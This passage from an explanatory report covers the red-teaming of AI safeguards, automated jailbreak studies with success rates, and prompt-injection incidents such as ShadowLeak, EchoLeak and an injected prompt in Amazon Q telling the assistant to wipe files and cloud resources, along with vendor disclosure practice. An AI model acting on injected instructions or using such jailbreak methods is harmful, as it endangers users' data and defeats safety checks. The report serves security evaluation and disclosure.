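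AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed some by retraining its classifiers and others by changing the product's code or how it enforced its policies. Some flaws had let harmful material enter or leave the product without passing through moderation, so a test of the classifier alone would have missed them. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many moderation flags, which in normal use would probably have led OpenAI to ban the attacker. OpenAI reports that AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger.

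VentureBeat reports that before ChatGPT Agent launched, 16 outside researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, that 16 of these attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers used the findings to make repairs. CAISI then found its two flaws in the released product. Biosafety experts looking for dangerous answers would have had little reason to look for a way to take over the agent's computer, so vendors need testers with a range of skills.

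AISI is independent of OpenAI but depends on its cooperation. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work as voluntary and says it is meant to inform governments about risks and help developers strengthen their systems. Under a similar arrangement with Anthropic, CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the company's safeguards.

Later results were mixed. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) covers a December 2025 study by AISI. Universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, but the safeguards of every system tested could still be bypassed. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That weakens the hope that only a few human experts will be able to find them. According to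 The Decoder, AISI also found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards over several rounds before OpenAI published the model's system card on 9 July 2026. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. With these jailbreaks, an attacker did not need a new one for each step, contrary to OpenAI's assumption.

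OpenAI says that before launch it worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI was describing known attacks and AISI was predicting variants. OpenAI also says it mitigated every finding from four private testing organisations before launch, but this doesn't show whether variants would still work.

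AISI again had help that criminals would lack. It could read the safety monitor's reasoning and exact policy, and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. But OpenAI did not report in its summary how many moderation flags these attacks raised, so there is no basis for assuming that account bans would have stopped them, as they probably would have in 2025. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of the biological cases it should have caught but only 80.6% of the cyber cases, which may help explain why AISI found cyber jailbreaks so quickly. AISI had listed no post about these safeguard tests on its blog by late October 2026, so the public account comes from OpenAI, whose product was being tested.

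### Testing again after an update

A repaired product can become vulnerable again when the vendor changes the model or adds a feature. Vendors can guard against this by replaying every past attack before each release, using regression tests like the one added to redis-py.

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, tests whether fixes hold from outside the companies that make them. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 known jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The fall suggests that Anthropic's newer safeguards stopped many old techniques. Hall calls 11 a minimum, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, which cut testing short, and he expected 0DIN's community of researchers to find more once they could try their own techniques.

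Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, so readers cannot calculate success rates from the counts, and does not explain how 0DIN decided that a jailbreak had worked. The post also attributes Fable's suspension to a viral jailbreak by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, but most other accounts cite Amazon's report. 0DIN benefits if readers worry about old jailbreaks, because it sells a scanner for AI flaws, which the post advertises. However, the post also credits Anthropic with real progress, which is less useful for selling a scanner.

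The 0DIN run took place before Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier on 1 July, so it can't show whether that repair worked. Hall also doesn't say which subjects the eleven jailbreaks covered. If they didn't involve cybersecurity, the new classifier would not be expected to stop them.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives far more detail. It first appeared in June 2026, so its tests of Fable 5 probably also predate the new classifier. A later revision added Fable 5.1.

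Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and had an uncensored open model write the attacks. In a tree search, the attacking model tried several versions of a prompt, dropped the weak ones and developed the rest. In a persuasion attack, it reworded the request once, for example by appealing to authority. Other attacks disguised the request in set ways, such as with ciphers or role-play templates. Five models from different companies judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

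| Success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, counting only prompts the model answered | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Cybersecurity requests, persuasion and tree search together | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

The fixed disguises almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two models, but tree search succeeded many times more often. A vendor that tested only the fixed disguises would have concluded that both models were nearly immune.

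The newest model also did worst overall. Persuasion succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1, out of 7,826 attempts each. Test results for Fable 5 would therefore have been a poor guide to how well its successor resists persuasion, the attack that took the fewest resources in the study.

Some of the difference may come from the tests, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have improved all the attacks about equally, and says the gap in tree search disappears if only answered prompts count. But the study's figures for that comparison are 9.74% and 12.07%, so a gap remains, which weakens the argument. Even so, the change of attacker seems unlikely to explain all of the eighteenfold rise for persuasion attacks. Franco could settle the question by running the new attacker against Fable 5, but has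 not done so.

The study provides even less evidence about the July repair. The number of successful attacks on cybersecurity requests rose from 4 on Fable 5 to 17 on Fable 5.1, both low out of roughly 1,450 attempts. But Franco did not try Amazon's technique and says the tests do not model the filters and monitoring of a finished product. Neither this study nor 0DIN's replay can confirm or refute Anthropic's 99% figure.

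Franco heads the laboratory that built HackAgent, the open-source tool used for the attacks, and so has an interest in showing that it works. The judging was at least consistent across the three models, although one judge confirmed only 20.0% of the answers it saw and another 66.5%. If all five judges had to agree, the combined rates for persuasion and tree search would fall to 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. The models would stay in the same order, but nobody has checked the judgements by hand on a large scale.

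Vendors can publish this kind of comparison themselves. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it issued a new document with a section on safeguards. Such a document would be more useful if it also listed earlier jailbreaks and showed whether each one was still blocked.

### Checking harmless requests

Franco's results also show why testing only with attacks can mislead. Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of the prompts in the persuasion and tree-search tests, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. An empty answer can't be harmful, so a model that answers less will look safer. Among the prompts they answered, tree search broke the two models at almost the same rate. Every prompt in the study was an attempt to get something harmful, so the study can't show how often Fable 5 would refuse an innocent user.

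To measure how a repair affects harmless requests, a tester sends the same set to the product before and after the repair and examines the ones whose outcome changed. Many requests in the set should resemble the attack, such as ordinary debugging and security work for a cyber jailbreak.

Small changes take a lot of requests to detect. If the false-positive rate rises from p₁ to p₂, separate random samples from before and after the repair each need about

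n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, a tester needs about 23,500 requests in each sample. A vendor with millions of users can easily collect that many, but an outside researcher may not be able to.

OpenAI publishes results for harmful and harmless biology requests side by side. These scores cover the model's own answers, without the separate monitors.

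| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe: unsafe answers | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Dual-use: unsafe answers | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Harmless: unnecessary refusals | 8.3% | 1.1% |

OpenAI calls this a slight loss of safety and a meaningful reduction in unnecessary refusals. The update would look like a clear success to someone who saw only the last row, and like a mistake to someone who saw only the first two.

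OpenAI also says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledges that they can interfere with harmless work, and lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Because "potentially harmful" activity can include a defender's ordinary work, the tenfold increase alone does not show how many more attacks the safeguards stop.

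## Telling users and publishing what was fixed

After repairing a flaw, a vendor has to decide whom to tell and how much to say. A useful notice states whose data was at risk, for how long, whether the logs show that anyone exploited the flaw, what the vendor changed, and what users must do. An administrator who knows the dates, for example, can search email from that period.

In March 2023, a caching fault showed users other people's data. OpenAI's post on the leak is a good example of disclosure, except that it gave no advice to the people whose payment details might have leaked, even though some of those details had been emailed to other users. OpenAI wrote that it had contacted these people and was "confident that there is no ongoing risk". The individual notices may have included advice.

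OpenAI was much less open about ShadowLeak, the flaw that let a malicious email make Deep Research send out a user's data. Radware reported it on 18 June 2025 and heard little back. OpenAI was still working on the fix in mid-July, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, launched ChatGPT Agent and warned that a malicious email could make it leak data. He didn't mention that OpenAI already had a report of such a flaw in Deep Research.

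Altman had good reason not to describe an attack that still worked, but OpenAI could have advised Deep Research users to disconnect their Gmail for a few weeks without giving details. In 2023, users had seen strangers' chat titles on their own screens, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. ShadowLeak's victims could see no sign of the attack, so they depended much more on the company to warn them.

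### What a clean log search shows

Vendors often write that they have "no evidence of exploitation". This is good evidence that nobody exploited the flaw only if an attack would have left traces and the vendor looked for them. Let *q* be the probability of exploitation before the search, and *d* the probability that the search would find traces of an attack if there had been one. If the search finds nothing,

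P(exploited | nothing found) = q(1 − d) ÷ (1 − qd)

Suppose *q* is 10%. If the search would find nine attacks in ten, a clean result lowers the probability to 1.1%. If it would find only one in ten, the probability is still 9.1%, and if attacks leave no trace, it stays at 10%.

OpenAI said it had not confirmed any leaks before 20 March 2023. This is fairly weak evidence that none occurred, because the company improved its logging for this kind of fault only afterwards, and the older logs may have been less likely to show one.

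Amazon Web Services (AWS) was more specific in January 2026 about a weakness in four of its public code projects. *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) names the logs AWS checked, which covered the projects' builds and related activity in its cloud accounts. AWS concluded that only the researchers who reported the weakness had exploited it. Outsiders can't repeat that search, but they can judge whether those logs would have shown an attack.

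### The Italian case over the 2023 leak

A company may also have to tell a regulator. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, it must report a data breach to a supervisory authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI published its account of the leak within four days, but Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, later accused the company of never reporting the breach to it.

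The Rome court's judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) sets out the history. On 30 March 2023, after press reports of the leak, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered several changes, including a campaign in the main Italian media to explain how ChatGPT used personal data. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month media campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante announced the decision on 20 December.

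Only one of the five charges concerned the leak. The others were that OpenAI had not established a legal basis for training its models, had not told users enough about its use of their data, had no system for checking their ages, and had not run the campaign ordered in 2023.

The court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. If a company has its only European base in one EU country, that country's regulator leads on cases that cross borders. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that the Garante should have passed the whole case to Ireland.

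The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections and did not decide whether the company should have reported the leak, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. In a June summary, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the charges. Whether OpenAI broke the reporting rule was therefore still undecided more than three years after the leak.

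### CVEs for services that customers can't patch

Companies often learn of a flaw in their software from its CVE entry. Such entries were long rare for hosted services, because vendors used the CVE catalogue mainly to tell customers to install an update. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) quotes a 2019 rule that allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw if it "requires customer or peer action to resolve". Microsoft usually issued no CVE when it repaired a flaw on its own servers, because customers usually had nothing to do.

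In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers did not have to act. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) cites newer CVE rules, under which a vendor should publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if someone outside the company needs to act or assess the risk. Microsoft accepted that some customers would not want to read about flaws they could do nothing about, so it labelled these entries and let customers filter them out. It has continued the practice, as CIRCL's *Azure Monitor Action Group Notification System Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) shows.

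EchoLeak, the flaw that let an attacker extract company data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, got a CVE under this policy. Its entry, reproduced in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence, only as a way for an attacker to use "AI command injection" to disclose information over a network.

| | OpenAI's post on the March 2023 leak | EchoLeak's CVE entry |
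| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose data was at risk | 1.2% of active Plus subscribers for payment details; an unstated number of users for chat titles | Names the product but gives no number of customers |
| For how long | Nine hours for payment details, possibly with earlier cases | Not stated |
| What the logs show | OpenAI searched its logs and had not confirmed any earlier leak | No log search mentioned |
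| What the vendor changed | A library patch, a check on who owns the data, better logging | Not stated |
| What users must do | No advice | Nothing, according to the label for hosted services |

The entry also includes an assessment by the US agency CISA, which listed exploitation as "none" based on what it knew three days after the flaw became public. A company checking its mailboxes for hostile emails would not learn from the entry when the exposure began or what to look for. The entry does link to the researchers' detailed account of the attack, so in practice customers relied on the researchers for most of what they learned.

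### Copilot's missing audit records

Companies keep audit logs, which record who opened which file, to investigate leaks and to prove that they protect sensitive data. When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file, the log should show that Copilot opened it for them. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that the log showed no access if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file, as he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He had been testing a product that relied on the log, and concluded that ordinary users could trigger the fault by accident.

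Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes information missing from the audit records for files in SharePoint Online. An investigator might therefore still have seen from an entry that someone had used Copilot, but not which file Copilot had opened.

Microsoft completed a server-side fix on 17 August but did not issue a CVE. It first told Korman that CVEs were for fixes customers had to install. When he pointed out that this contradicted its published policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

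The second reason does match the 2024 policy, as Korman accepts. But the CVE rules that Microsoft cited when it announced that policy also cover flaws whose risk someone else has to assess, and only customers could assess the risk of this one. A hospital that had cleared an employee because the log showed no access to a patient's file might need to reopen the case. The repair made later records more reliable but could not add the ones Copilot had failed to write. Without those records, any search for past misuse was also much less likely to find it.

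Microsoft wrote in 2022 that it notifies customers when it detects that a flaw has affected them, and that it keeps these notices as targeted as possible. That policy works poorly here because Microsoft would need the missing records, among other evidence, to identify those customers. A general notice would have reached some companies that had lost nothing, but Microsoft's 2024 system would have let them filter it out.

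Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the same flaw a year earlier. If Microsoft had told customers then, they could at least have treated the logs with caution.

A repair to a log can also fail unnoticed. The monitoring company Datadog found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, was not logging some administrator actions, such as changing who could use an agent. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October 2025. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), logging for two of the four affected kinds of event later became unreliable again and was still unreliable in March 2026. A customer who knew about the first gap could have tested for the second by performing one of these actions and checking whether it was logged.

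### The malicious prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025 an attacker added a prompt to Amazon Q's extension for VS Code that instructed the coding assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released version 1.84.0 with the prompt in it on 17 July. The version remained available until 19 July, according to TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security*. The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they had deliberately made the prompt defective and wanted to see whether Amazon would admit to the breach.

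AWS replaced the stolen credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. But Corey Quinn complained in Last Week in AWS that it had withdrawn the bad version silently, without a security advisory or changelog entry. AWS published its first bulletin on the evening of 23 July, after 404 Media published *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. Kevin McLaughlin pointed out in The Information that an earlier warning would have let customers check their computers at once.

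In its first bulletin on the Amazon Q extension, AWS told customers to update but was misleading about what had happened. The bulletin described an "attempted" code change, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). Two days later, AWS revised the bulletin, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), to acknowledge that the malicious code had reached users, though a syntax error had stopped it from running. AWS told customers to remove existing copies of version 1.84.0 because they still contained the code.

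AWS had also said early on that the attack had affected no customer resources. Quinn objected that the company couldn't know this, because the prompt told the assistant to record its deletions in a file on the victim's computer, where AWS couldn't see it. The syntax error is a better argument because it doesn't depend on anyone finding traces. An outsider with a copy of 1.84.0 could also check it. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* reports that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines. Both accounts could be true if the code started and then failed.

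AWS was more open about the cause. Its CodeBuild service automatically builds and tests proposed changes to a project, including changes from strangers. The attacker submitted a change whose code read an access token from the build system's memory, and AWS had given that token permission to alter the project. In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) advises customers not to build strangers' changes automatically, to remove write permissions that a build does not need, and to check their logs for unusual use of the credentials. AWS explains that extra protection for the memory is not enough, because code running in a build can reach anything the build can reach.

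Bargury wanted a fuller account, including when the attacker had obtained the token, what else it gave access to, and how long other AWS projects had been vulnerable. On 25 August, a month after the bulletins, Wiz reported that it had obtained a token from another AWS project by exploiting a mistake in the rule that decided whose changes CodeBuild would run. eSecurity Planet's *AWS Console Supply Chain Flaw Could Have Enabled GitHub Repo Hijacks* notes that this worked despite the protections AWS had added after the Amazon Q attack. AWS corrected the rule within 48 hours and then checked all its other public projects for the same mistake. In its January 2026 bulletin, AWS concluded that such rules need auditing.

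### How much detail to publish

Detailed publication helps other companies find the same flaw in their own systems. CodeBuild users could use the companion bulletin to check which changes from strangers CodeBuild was building for them, but the first statement, about an "attempted" change, gave them little to act on. Publication by researchers can also lead a vendor to inform its users. In October 2025 AWS issued *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin on prompt injection in those two coding tools, which begins by citing Rehberger's posts on the subject.

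But the same details help attackers while other products still have the flaw. This may have happened in the three days between Parameter Labs' report and MathLive's safer release. OpenAI also published its 2023 post before the redis-py repair was complete, though the post probably helped attackers little because developers had already discussed the fault in public.

Most of what users need from a notice carries little of this risk. Microsoft could have told customers that Copilot's audit records from before 18 August 2025 might be incomplete, without describing how to avoid leaving a record. A vendor can say whose data was at risk, when, and what users should do, and withhold the technical explanation until others with the same flaw have had time to fix it. In 2022, Microsoft argued similarly that customers should have time to act before wider publication, and it encouraged researchers to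 publish once it had fully fixed a flaw.

Delaying disclosure makes less sense if attackers can already see the flaw. The malicious version of Amazon Q was on users' computers, where anyone could read its code, so four days of silence after its withdrawal hid little from attackers and left users without a warning. When a flaw is fixed on the server, outsiders can't compare the old and new code, so withholding the explanation hides more from them.

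Prompt injection makes it harder to choose a publication date, because a published trick may keep working on other products, or on another part of the same one, long after the original repair. Ravia's list of the domains Copilot trusted was public for a year before Microsoft repaired SearchLeak, and an attacker could have used it in that time to look for another way to get data out. Microsoft already had the list, so keeping it secret would have withheld it mainly from outside researchers, and outside researchers found and reported the Bing route.
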